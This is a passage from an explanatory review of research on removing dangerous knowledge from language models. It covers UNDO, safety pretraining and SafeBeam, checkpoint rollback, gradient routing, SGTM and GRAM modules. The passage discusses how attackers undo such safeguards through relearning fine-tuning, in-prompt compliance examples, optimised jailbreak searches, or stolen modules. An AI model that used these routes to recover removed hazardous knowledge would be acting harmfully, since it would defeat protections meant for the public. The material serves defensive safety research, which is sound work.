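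The Gemma repair used well below 1% of retraining compute and improved resistance to relearning. It can't be plotted on the curve because calculating a robustness share requires a filtered baseline, and no Gemma-2-2B trained without the WMDP material was available. The repaired model also lost about 5 points on MMLU, so part of its robustness may come from general damage. A developer would want to see a repair of the same relative size that fully restored the model.

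Roger would bet that UNDO makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass its safeguards, even at 1% of the compute. This is a more modest claim than robustness to fine-tuning, because a jailbreak doesn't change the weights. It would mainly interest a company that keeps its weights private. Lee and colleagues tested only relearning, not jailbreaks.

### Damaging only some of the weights

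Much of the compute UNDO uses goes to repairing skills that the developer never wanted to damage. If the developer could damage only the weights that matter most for the unwanted capability, the repair might be much shorter. Roger guessed that more targeted noise could make nearly perfect robustness possible with a 1% compute budget. Another participant in the discussion, who also worked on unlearning, had found that more selective updates helped more than any other approach. Lee and colleagues list targeted damage and pruning among the directions for further work.

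A developer could look for these weights with interpretability tools, which are used to study what the parts of a network do. Even an imperfect search should save compute if it is better than chance at finding the relevant weights, because the developer could then retrain fewer of the others.

But missing the wrong weights could undo the benefit. In the earlier invented two-weight network, relearning would be as fast as before if the search found b, which blocked the output, but missed a. Similarly, the birthdays that Deeb and Roger stored in one half of a model's layers came back after unlearning changed only the other half. Uniform damage avoids this problem because it reaches every weight.

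Damaging a useful weight by mistake makes the repair longer, but missing an important one may leave the knowledge recoverable. A cautious developer would therefore damage more weights than the search identifies, just as O'Brien and colleagues accepted many false alarms from their keyword filter. As the search becomes more uncertain, this approach gets closer to damaging the whole network.

In the discussion, Bruce Lee suggested that success would depend on how broad the capability is and how widely it is spread through the weights. Interpretability research has often traced the recall of individual facts to particular parts of a model, which makes facts good candidates for removal. Deception is much harder to isolate, because a model that deceives has to represent the truth, plausible alternatives and what other people believe, and it needs most of these abilities for harmless tasks too.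 Knowledge of dangerous biology probably falls between the two, since it includes some isolated facts and a lot of general science.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* expresses doubt that precise removal can work in today's networks at all, because capabilities share so much structure. It concludes that robust unlearning with little compute is probably out of reach until the largest models are sparse and fully interpretable. But the experiments with UNDO don't show how finely a capability can be separated from related ones, which determines how much retraining compute targeted damage would require.

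## Does it matter when in pretraining an intervention is applied?

A developer can also retrain partially by intervening in only one part of the training run, such as the last phase. Most of the direct evidence on timing concerns propensities, particularly how readily a model complies with harmful requests. The evidence on knowledge is indirect and suggests that a late intervention leaves intact most of what the model learned earlier.

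### Four starting points for safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Two of their schedules began with text rated safe and added safety data after 20% or 60% of the run. A third included it from the start (0%). The fourth never added it (100%), which amounts to filtering out harmful text for the whole run.

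The safety data came from harmful web pages. A language model rewrote many of these pages to keep the facts but explain the risks, and turned the worst into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request. In one set of runs, Sam and colleagues also inserted a warning tag at random in about 5% of token positions in harmful text, so that the model being trained would learn to associate the tag with harm.

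A decoding method called SafeBeam uses the warning tag. Ordinary decoding in these experiments picks each token from the model's ten most likely candidates. SafeBeam tracks ten possible continuations at once and checks how likely the tag is to come next in each. It drops the half where the tag is most likely, then continues with the most likely of the remaining continuations.

Sam and colleagues tested the models straight after pretraining, after instruction training that included refusals, and after further fine-tuning on school maths problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this can weaken a model's refusals. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with. In a separate test, a program spent 500 steps searching for a jailbreak against each model.

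| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreak | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four straight after pretraining. Sam and colleagues conclude that earlier intervention is generally better. The table supports this for SafeBeam in three of the four tests, but less clearly for ordinary decoding after the maths fine-tuning, where the paper gives the best start as 20% in one place and "0% or 20%" in another. In the other tests, ordinary decoding was safest when the model was trained on some safe text before the intervention began. The error bars come from five rounds of sampling, so they don't show how much the results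 would vary between training runs, and small differences between start times could be due to chance.

Earlier safety data did not make the models noticeably less useful. With ordinary decoding, models that started safety training at 0% or 20% of pretraining complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, an early start led to slightly more refusals, but the answers the models did give were more helpful.

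An earlier study by an overlapping team gives an idea of the size of these effects. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, developed the safety data and SafeBeam, and trained models of the same size. They measured attack success after the same kind of maths fine-tuning:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Safe text only | 43.8% |
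| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% |

The moral education data consists of articles explaining why the requests in the refusal conversations are harmful. Adding the warning tags and SafeBeam lowered the compliance rate to about 8%. Filtering alone made the model 5 percentage points more likely to comply than no filtering, while filtering combined with new safety data roughly halved the rate.

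### Timing and amount change together

In Sam and colleagues' experiments, starting later also means using less safety data. The models train on 600 billion tokens of the mixture that includes safety data if it is introduced at the start of the run, 480 billion if it is introduced 20% of the way through, and 240 billion if it is introduced at 60%. If the proportions within the mixture stay the same, the 60% model is trained on half as much safety data as the 20% model. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't control for this.

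An apparent advantage of starting early could therefore come from having more safety data. This would naturally explain the SafeBeam results, because a model that has seen the warning tag more often should predict it better. It doesn't explain why, with ordinary decoding, the models that started at 20% and 60% beat the one that started at 0%, since they had less safety data. Perhaps a period of safe text helps the model learn from the safety data, or perhaps too much safety data is counterproductive.

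In a controlled experiment, every model would train on the same 240 billion tokens of the mixture and the same 360 billion tokens of safe text, and only the order would differ. One model could train on the mixture at the start, another in the middle and another at the end.

The schedules also omit the case that matters most for partial retraining, which is starting with ordinary unfiltered text and adding safety data later. A developer repairing an existing model would start from weights already trained on harmful text, so even a clear advantage for the 60% start would not show that the last 40% of a run is enough to repair such a model.

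### Complying and knowing

These experiments measure whether a model complies with harmful requests and don't test whether it has lost any knowledge. The rewritten pages keep facts from the originals by design, so a model trained on them could refuse every dangerous question and still retain the knowledge needed to answer.

Sam and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to distinguish safe from harmful passages using the activations in the model's last layer. The classifier did better when safety data was introduced earlier, especially when that data included warning tags. Clearer separation may help a model refuse, but it does not show that the model lacks harmful knowledge, since a model can represent a dangerous passage as harmful and still have learned its contents. Sam and colleagues expect that specific capabilities, such as those relevant to biological weapons, would need further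 work.

Filtering out dangerous biology made models durably ignorant of it, while filtering out harmful text in general made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. The proposed explanation for the higher compliance in *Safety Pretraining* is that a model needs some exposure to harmful behaviour to learn to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to propensities but not to knowledge, and suggest that this is why the results differ. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, so removing that text leaves the model no other source for it.

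An attacker also has to teach the model more to restore knowledge than to restore a behavior. If a filter removes 1,000 independent facts, fine-tuning on 100 of them doesn't teach the model the other 900. But a model fine-tuned to comply with 100 harmful requests will probably comply with many others too, because complying is one general habit. Similarly, the model already has the language skills to write an insult, even if a filter removed insults from its training data.

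O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on two instruction-trained models from *Safety Pretraining*, one a baseline and the other described as filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples and gave them 250 new requests. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1, based on how far each model tried to help and succeeded. After full fine-tuning, the baseline scored 0.55 and the filtered model 0.56. When the researchers put examples of compliance in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the baseline scored 0.67 and the filtered model 0.85. Filtering gave no protection against fine-tuning here and made the model more vulnerable to examples in its prompt.

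The result fits the hypothesis, but the comparison may not isolate filtering. The name of the published filtered model suggests that its training data also included rewritten harmful text, refusals and warning tags. If so, the result would be weaker evidence of what filtering does on its own. It would also be more discouraging for safety pretraining as a defence of open-weight models, because even filtering combined with these other measures failed to withstand deliberate fine-tuning.

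The distinction between knowledge and propensity is still a hypothesis, which O'Brien and colleagues present as speculation. The biology and toxicity experiments used different filters, model sizes and tests, any of which could help explain why their results differed. A cleaner test would train two models on the same corpus, with a body of facts filtered out for one and a type of behaviour filtered out for the other, then give both relearning tests of the same size. Rathi and Radford's results also complicate the idea that a model must see a subject to learn to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, their token-filtered model reliably refused medical questions, although it had been trained on almost no medical text.

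### Adding a safety objective late in training

The idea that safety training works better when applied from the start predates these experiments. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, aiming to keep them from producing offensive comments, personal information and badly formatted code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training text.

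Conditional training was the most successful method overall. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment, depending on the segment's score, and trains the model to predict both the markers and the text. When the model generates text, it starts from the "good" marker. The model can therefore learn from bad text without imitating it by default. SafeBeam similarly relies on a tag learned from harmful text. On offensive language, conditional training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

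Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training from the start with ordinary pretraining followed by conditional training on 1.6 billion tokens (about half the pretraining text) or 330 million (about a tenth). Starting early reduced offensive text much more than either late version. As in the later work, the late versions also had less training with the safety objective, so either timing or amount could explain the difference. Unlike Sam and colleagues' schedules, this comparison includes models that were trained on unfiltered text before the intervention began.

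Korbak and colleagues also tried filtering, which lowered the rate of unwanted text and kept lowering it as training went on. This is consistent with the results on harmful requests, because a filtered model may produce fewer insults unprompted and still be easy to persuade or fine-tune into producing them. Propensities, like knowledge, need separate tests for the rate in normal use and the resistance to attack.

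In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues taught the warning tags either during pretraining or only in instruction training. After fine-tuning on maths, attack success was about 8% with the early tags and about 30% with the late ones. Instruction training involves far less text, so here too the amount of tagged data changed along with the timing. The comparison is still useful to a developer deciding whether a brief late intervention can replace a long early one, since the brief one would save compute.

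*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) studies training between pretraining and instruction training, using synthetic documents that describe facts, rules or motivations meant to influence a model's later behaviour. The documents resemble ordinary pretraining text instead of conversations, and the experiments mix them with an equal amount of ordinary data. The study varies the amount of alignment data from 1 million to 1 billion tokens at a fixed point in training, on three existing models, including the 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3. The experiments on start times do not control for the amount of alignment data.

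Some evidence also suggests that late data can have a large immediate effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how text about AI systems affects the behaviour of models trained on it, reports that introducing such data later consistently produced greater changes in misalignment before instruction training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) appears to cite the same research for nearly the opposite finding, that data placed near the end is somewhat less effective. Both statements could be true if late data changes the base model more but its effect survives later training less well, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on either alone.

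Filtering and added data can also work together to change a model's propensities. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding positive examples of AI behaviour led to slightly less misalignment in models whose data had been filtered of all discussion of AI than in unfiltered models. *Safety Pretraining* similarly found that safe text worked badly alone but well with new safety data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats this use of synthetic documents as a separate line of research from removing knowledge. A late stage of training on synthetic documents may work well for changing how a model tends to act, but it does not train the model to lose facts it has already learned.

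### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers usually save checkpoints, or complete copies of the weights, at intervals during training. To remove a topic, a developer could load an earlier checkpoint, filter the remaining data and continue from there. If the checkpoint comes after a share r of the run, the compute fraction is

compute fraction = 1 − r

Restarting pretraining from a checkpoint 60% of the way through takes 40% as much compute as a full retrain. It also keeps everything the model learned before that checkpoint, including any unwanted knowledge.

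This way of limiting retraining is best known from SISA training (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated), which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, for example by voting. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves a checkpoint before each new slice. To delete a record, the developer finds the model that trained on it, returns to the checkpoint before the slice containing the record and retrains from there without it. The resulting model has never trained on the record, so no relearning test is needed to establish that the record was removed.

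SISA saves the most when there is little to delete. Consider a single model that reads each document once, in random order. If the developer wants to delete n documents, the first of them appears on average after 1/(n + 1) of the run. Going back to just before that point means repeating

n / (n + 1)

of the training. That is 50% for one document, 90% for nine and 99% for ninety-nine. The keyword filter of O’Brien and colleagues flagged about 35 million pretraining documents, so excluding all of them would mean starting again from the beginning. Splitting the data among several models would not help, because each would have trained on some of the flagged documents.

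Restarting from the 60% checkpoint removes a whole subject only approximately. It would completely remove the facts that the model first encountered after the checkpoint. If a fact appears m times at random points in the run, the chance that every appearance falls in the last 40% is 0.4^m. That is 40% for a fact that appears once, 6.4% for one that appears three times and about 0.01% for one that appears ten times. Restarting would therefore work best on the rarest facts, because the well-documented knowledge that a model learns most reliably would almost always have appeared before the checkpoint.

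The checkpoint is also likely to be close to the finished model in ability, because models improve fastest early in training. If the loss on the unwanted subject falls in proportion to steps^(−k), as in the earlier estimate for UNDO, then after 60% of the run it is only 5% above its final value for k = 0.1, and 11% above it for k = 0.2. Even after 5% of the run, the loss is just 35% above its final value for k = 0.1, and restarting there would take 95% of the compute of a full retrain. The exponents are illustrative, but with any curve that falls steeply at first, a developer has to give up most of the saving in compute to get back to a model that knows little about the subject.

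Training on filtered data after the restart might make the model forget some of what it learned before. But removing a subject from the data does not directly train the model to forget it, and Korbak and colleagues cite research showing that large language models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data, with larger models more resistant. Clean training also does not necessarily remove old information from the weights. In the image classifiers of Siddiqui and colleagues, which had a different starting point, it even restored what unlearning had suppressed.

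With the same amount of compute, UNDO probably offers more robustness than rollback. In the small language models of Lee and colleagues, the roughly linear relationship between compute and robustness suggests that UNDO would reach about two-thirds of the filtered baseline's advantage with 40% of its training steps. Rollback has no step that damages the stored knowledge. It needs no teacher model, uses the developer's normal training program, and should preserve general performance well, but these advantages matter little if an attacker can recover the knowledge from the checkpoint's weights.

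Rollback would be much more useful if the unwanted material came late in the run. One schedule from Sam and colleagues adds safety data at 60%, and a checkpoint saved just before the switch has trained only on text rated safe. A developer could restart from that checkpoint to remove everything learned from the later mixture, though the model would keep anything it had learned from unsafe text that the rating missed. This requires planning the order of the data before training, and it doesn't help with an existing model trained on everything in random order.

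### Filtering only one phase

The start of annealing is an obvious place to restart training, since only about 9% of the compute remained at that point in O'Brien and colleagues' runs. But all of their filtered models used a filter both before and during annealing, and only its strength varied. Their results therefore don't directly measure the effect of filtering only one phase.

The comparison of filter strengths doesn't show which phase matters more either. Adding the classifier to the keyword filter lets more documents through. This raised the multiple-choice biology score by 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points when done in pretraining and lowered it by 1.4 to 1.5 points when done in annealing. These differences are within the range of chance for a test of this size. They also depend only on the doubtful documents that the keyword list flagged and the classifier approved, whereas an unfiltered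 phase would include all the clearly relevant ones.

The keyword list flagged about 8 million documents in the annealing data and 35 million in the pretraining data. If only the annealing data were filtered, the model would still train on about four-fifths of the flagged documents. Some of these would be false alarms, but the model would have plenty of opportunity to learn the subject.

Annealing could still matter more than its share of documents suggests. About 30% of the annealing text in these runs was academic material, and O'Brien and colleagues chose a mixture that would help the unfiltered model do well on the biology questions. The learning rate also rises again at the start of annealing and then falls to zero, so the model's final large updates come from this data. Filtering the annealing data might noticeably lower the released model's score, but a lower score would not show that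 the model had lost what it learned from the first 500 billion tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues have published the unfiltered model's checkpoint from just before annealing, so a direct test would take fairly little compute. They would need to anneal that checkpoint on the filtered data and give the resulting model the same relearning test as their other models. At the speed of their original runs, the annealing would take about 1,400 processor-hours, or 11 hours on their cluster of 128 processors. If the new model relearned biology as quickly as the unfiltered one, the late filter would have added no robustness. If it relearned as slowly as the fully filtered models, developers could get nearly all the benefit with less than a tenth of the compute.

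Filtering pretraining but not annealing looks even less promising. If the flagged annealing documents are of average length, they contain about 4.7 billion tokens, roughly fifteen times as many as the largest relearning test used. Many of these documents are harmless, and the rest are less concentrated than the papers used in that test. But an unfiltered annealing phase would still teach the model much of the material that had been filtered out of pretraining.

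## Can knowledge be made removable within a single training run?

Partial retraining takes a lot of compute because ordinary training spreads unwanted knowledge through weights that the developer wants to keep. A developer who chooses the topic before the run starts can instead train the model on everything while steering what it learns about that topic into a small set of weights, then delete those weights.

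### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. The size and direction of each change come from the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, the rule is

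change in weight w from example x = −η × m(w, x) × ∂L(x)/∂w

where η is the learning rate and m is usually 0 or 1. If m is always 1, this is ordinary training. If m is 0, the example leaves that weight alone, although the weight can still take part in the prediction.

Cloud and colleagues argue for routing over filtering the data with the same labels because routing works even when the labels miss some of the relevant text, through an effect they call absorption. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the token "California" to a single number in the activations. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

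They then tried to remove knowledge of stories about trees and forests from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added extra units to some layers, routed the labelled tree stories to those units during training, deleted the units, and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. When some tree stories had no label, routing removed more than filtering did, even after fine-tuning on 64 tree stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method, and routing only matched RMU once the researchers allowed for its general damage to the model.

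The method was still rough when tested on a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the units reserved for virology raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 rise on biology papers. A short repair fixed most of this. After further fine-tuning on two biology documents, which is a very weak relearning test, the loss on biology papers was still 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for web text.

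### How SGTM divides the model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a cleaner version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP, made up of thousands of small units. Before training, the developer reserves a few of these in every layer for the unwanted topic. In the experiments, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP units. The developer also sorts the training text into three groups, which the program treats differently:

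| Text | Weights used to predict | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted topic | All | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The model learns to work without the reserved weights from the confidently labelled text. This text can be a small sample. In one experiment, it was 10% of the text outside the unwanted topic. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

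The earlier method blocked gradients at the activations, which also changed the gradients reaching earlier layers. SGTM calculates the whole gradient and discards the unwanted parts just before the update, so the reserved weights get the same gradients as in ordinary training. The difference was large in a test on Wikipedia, where the earlier method finished with about the same losses as a filtered model had reached after 20% of training.

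### Why unlabelled examples end up in the reserved weights

A toy model with two weights shows how absorption can work. The model's output on the unwanted topic is f + r, where f is a reserved weight and r is an ordinary one. The correct output is 1, and both weights start at zero. Suppose labelled examples, which change only f, raise it to 0.9. An unlabelled example on the same topic then produces an error of 0.1. Training splits the correction equally between the weights, so f ends at 0.95 and r at 0.05. After the developer deletes f, the output is 0.05.

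With filtering, the model has no reserved weight f and never trains on the labelled examples. It still trains on the unlabelled ones, which raise the ordinary weight r all the way to 1. Routing does better because f has already learned most of what the model could learn from the unlabelled examples, leaving little error for r to correct.

This depends on the missed examples resembling the labelled ones. If the labels cover textbook virology but miss laboratory protocols, f may not help predict the protocols, and r will learn them.

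Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic. Unlabelled Spanish text produced larger relative changes in the reserved weights than in the ordinary ones, which fits the absorption explanation. But both languages changed the ordinary weights by similar amounts, so size alone can't explain why those weights learned so little Spanish. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters too.

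They also measured how much Spanish the ordinary weights had learned, by comparing the model after deletion with ordinary models trained on English plus known amounts of Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had trained on 965,000. The leakage was therefore

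965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because an ordinary model learns from everything the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed at or below 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million parameters.

With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM finished worse at English than the filtered model, with about the same English loss as that model had reached after 80% of its training. But at any given level of English, SGTM was worse at Spanish than the filtered model. With perfect labels, there is no unlabelled Spanish to absorb, and SGTM could at best approach the result of filtering.

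### Removing biology from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own classifier, so the labeling errors occurred naturally. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that dropped only biology articles and a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science.

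The table shows what share of a full run's compute an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of text equally well. It also shows how many fine-tuning steps brought biology back to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 4–5% | 93% | 110% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% | 350 |
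| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% | 350 |

A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, a seventh as many as SGTM. The filtered models score above 100% on general knowledge because their whole compute budget went to the remaining text. SGTM's 95% is a compute penalty of 5%, although the paper gives 6% elsewhere.

The relearning test was large for the size of the model. Its 350 steps equaled 3.6% of the steps in pretraining and used 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds as many as in the whole corpus, mixed with an equal amount of other text.

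SGTM was just as hard to undo as the strict filter and kept far more knowledge of related subjects. It took 25 more steps (8%) to undo than the weak filter, but lost a good deal of medicine, chemistry and general knowledge. Its lower biology score before fine-tuning suggested a bigger advantage than it had in the relearning test. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same level of general knowledge, SGTM relearned biology in about the same time as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which they took as a sign that part of the removal was shallow.

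Shilov and colleagues accept that filtering might be practical in a setting like this one. Their case for SGTM is that leading models may learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses. The Spanish experiment supports that argument better than the Wikipedia one because the researchers could control how much the labels missed.

### Modules that a developer can supply or withhold

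SGTM also yields two models from one run, one before deletion and one after. A company might give the first to vetted biologists and the second to everyone else. But at SGTM's main settings, the model before deletion performed only as well on biology as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute. Looser masking raised this figure to 70%, but more biology knowledge then remained after deletion (12%, compared with about 5% for filtering).

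Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) with this use in mind. GRAM keeps a full-sized MLP, called the core, in every layer and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive topic. The output of the layer is

output = core(h) + Σ m_i × module_i(h)

where h is the input to the layer, and m_i is 1 if the developer supplies module i and 0 if the developer withholds it.

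When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns from it only some of the time, with a probability of 0.5 in the main experiment. On general text the core always learns, and in a fifth of batches the program also switches on a random module so that the core works with or without one.

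Letting the core learn from half of the virology text seems to defeat the purpose, and the probability that it learns from a given text needs careful tuning. Roland and colleagues varied this probability from 0 to 1 in a model trained on children's stories. They scored each result with a compute ratio, which is the share of its training that an unfiltered baseline needed to predict that kind of text equally well. Raising the probability from 0 to 1 increased the ratio for withheld topics after relearning from 0.78 to 0.97, which means that almost nothing had stayed in the modules at a probability of 1. General performance also rose, from 0.90 to 0.97.

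### Several filtered models from one run

The claim that GRAM replaces several filtered models rests on comparing versions of one GRAM model with separately trained filtered models. The stories experiment used models with 26 million parameters, a probability of 0.3, and four sensitive topics, including stories about aliens. Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models, one without the four topics and four with a single topic each. They then switched one GRAM model between the same five versions. MaxEnt, the unlearning method that aims for uniform guessing, started from the unfiltered baseline. The table gives average compute ratios.

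| Method | General stories | Supplied topics | Withheld topics | Withheld topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models score 0.78 on withheld topics, presumably because a story about aliens uses much the same language as any other children's story. The experiment shows that GRAM behaves like filtering, but in a setting where there is little knowledge to remove.

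A more demanding test of GRAM used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for private code. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general text and on both supplied and withheld topics. GRAM also resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's removal.

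The relearning test used 512 passages from each withheld topic, repeated up to 200 times. Each set of passages contains about half a million tokens, roughly 1.3% of the topic's training text. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited adversary and expect a larger test to recover more knowledge, as it would from a filtered model.

### When one run saves compute

GRAM needs one training run to do the work of five separately filtered models. The researchers shortened that run slightly to offset the modules' extra computation, so it used the same total computation as an ordinary run. The reported saving is therefore fivefold, and it grows with the number of versions a developer wants. Four modules allow sixteen combinations, and in the 800-million-parameter model, virology performance held steady with all four switched on. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM with the research company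 AE Studio, considers separate training runs for leading models prohibitively expensive.

A developer who wants a single model without virology needs only one filtered run, so GRAM saves no training runs. For the same compute, SGTM would make that model slightly worse at general knowledge than filtering would. Any advantage over filtering would have to come from better handling of imperfect labels.

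A simpler method saves as much compute. The developer trains one filtered model, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive topic. With the same compute, these adapters did about as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter test and tracked filtering as closely across model sizes. They did worse on general text in the small stories experiment, at 0.84. Most of the saving therefore comes from keeping each topic in separate weights, which doesn't require gradient routing.

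Roland and colleagues found two cases where GRAM did better than adapters. Adapters interfered with one another when the researchers switched on several at once. When they hid half of the labels from models of 400 million parameters, the ratio for withheld topics was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering or adapters. GRAM's general score was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. The researchers measured these ratios before any relearning test, and they had to change the sizes of the core and modules to get good results. They also hid the labels at random, which suits absorption, and they list errors that follow a pattern among the open questions.

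All of these savings depend on choosing the topics before training. If a developer learns after the run that another subject is dangerous, no module will contain it, and the developer must again choose between unlearning and retraining. Adding more modules at the start could reduce this risk. In the stories experiment, going from 4 to 20 modules left general performance at around 0.88, but the ratio for withheld topics rose modestly, staying between 0.65 and 0.74.

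Deleting a module also protects only the copies of the model it is deleted from. For an open-weight release, the developer would publish the core alone. A company serving several versions would have to keep the modules secure, because switching one back on restores knowledge of the topic to about the baseline's level without any fine-tuning. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49 million parameters, so a thief would need to copy only a small file, which would not exist if the developer had only filtered the training data.

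### Scale and entangled knowledge

The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, far less than a leading model uses. From 50 million parameters up, the compute ratio for withheld virology fell as the models grew, for both GRAM and filtering, in line with Rathi and Radford's results. Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at virology in absolute terms.

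Larger models also appeared to resist relearning better, but the test used half a million tokens at every model size. That is about a fifth of the virology text used to train the smallest model and about 0.2% of the virology text used to train the largest. Roland and colleagues point out that a fixed sample should have less effect on a larger model. The trend could be much weaker if the sample grew in proportion to the training data.

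The results at 5 billion parameters are hard to interpret for two further reasons. The researchers ran each method only once at 2 billion parameters and above. For the largest GRAM model, they also changed how the program combined gradients but kept a setting that compensated for the old approach, and that model's score on supplied virology was higher than they had intended. Nobody yet knows whether instruction training would preserve the separation between the core and its modules, and Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its production models.

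Entangled knowledge is a harder problem, because a filter narrow enough to spare general biology may leave in much of the knowledge needed to make a weapon. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities. They accept that removing one ability may inevitably harm others that depend on it, and claim only that routing could plausibly achieve a better trade-off. Roland and colleagues also acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible with any method.

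The Wikipedia experiment shows this trade-off, since in removing biology, SGTM also lost over a third of the compute value of the related subjects. It doesn't show that routing can isolate a dangerous skill that draws on many harmless ones, because the experiments define their topics by article category, source or keyword, and a skill like that has no such label.

A capable model might also infer the missing knowledge or get it from the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to share this weakness with filtering. In an online discussion, Roland and colleagues replied that a company can monitor what users put in the prompt, and that having a model process millions of tokens of virology takes more compute than using a model that already has the knowledge. Once the weights are public, the company can no longer monitor prompts, so the extra compute is the only deterrent left.

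## When is partial retraining worth its cost and risks?

UNDO removes knowledge more durably than brief fine-tuning, but it uses much more compute, though perhaps somewhat less than a full retrain. In the public discussion of the method, Roger doubted that developers would want this compromise. Most of his objections would apply to any attempt to repair a large model with part of a retraining run.

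### The case against a half-length run

Roger gave the example of an UNDO run that uses 50% of the compute of full retraining. He thought it would not be much cheaper than ordinary distillation from an unlearned or filtered model, would add a lot of risk to a potentially very expensive operation, and would be less robust than full retraining. He added that he might be wrong and that he had been too confident in saying nobody was interested in this option.

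Halving the compute may not save much if distillation is already efficient. If a full distillation took 10% of pretraining compute, as Roger had expected, a run half as long would save only 5% of pretraining compute and would make the removal weaker.

The risk of failure can cancel the saving altogether. As an invented example, suppose an UNDO run costs a fraction c of a full retrain and meets the developer's standard with probability p. If it fails, the developer does the full retrain after all, and that always works. The expected cost is

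c + (1 − p)

which is less than the cost of going straight to the full retrain, 1, only if p is greater than c. A run at half the compute therefore needs better than even odds. Counting operations instead of steps, as in the earlier estimate, 50% becomes about 67% in the arithmetic setting and 40% in the language setting, and the required odds change to match.

A full retrain may not always work, but the developer has at least trained a model that way before. An UNDO run can fail because the damage is too light to remove the knowledge or too heavy to repair within the budget. The range of damage that avoids both failures can be narrow, as it was in Lee and colleagues' Gemma-2-2B experiment.

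The odds of success also depend on how much robustness the developer requires. If robustness follows the linear trend from the language setting, using half the compute gives a robustness share of about 0.83. A developer who requires the filtered baseline's full robustness would have to reject that model even if the run went perfectly.

### The developers' replies

Bruce Lee's main reply was that UNDO lets a developer choose how much compute to trade for robustness. How much this is worth depends on the attackers. If their budgets vary widely, making the removed knowledge take eight times as much training to restore will stop some of them. If the developer is worried about one well-funded group, a partial increase in robustness may not stop it.

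He also said that unlearning needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, which matters when experts have to do the labelling. But Roger pointed out that the same labels could train a classifier for filtering, which removes much of unlearning's advantage.

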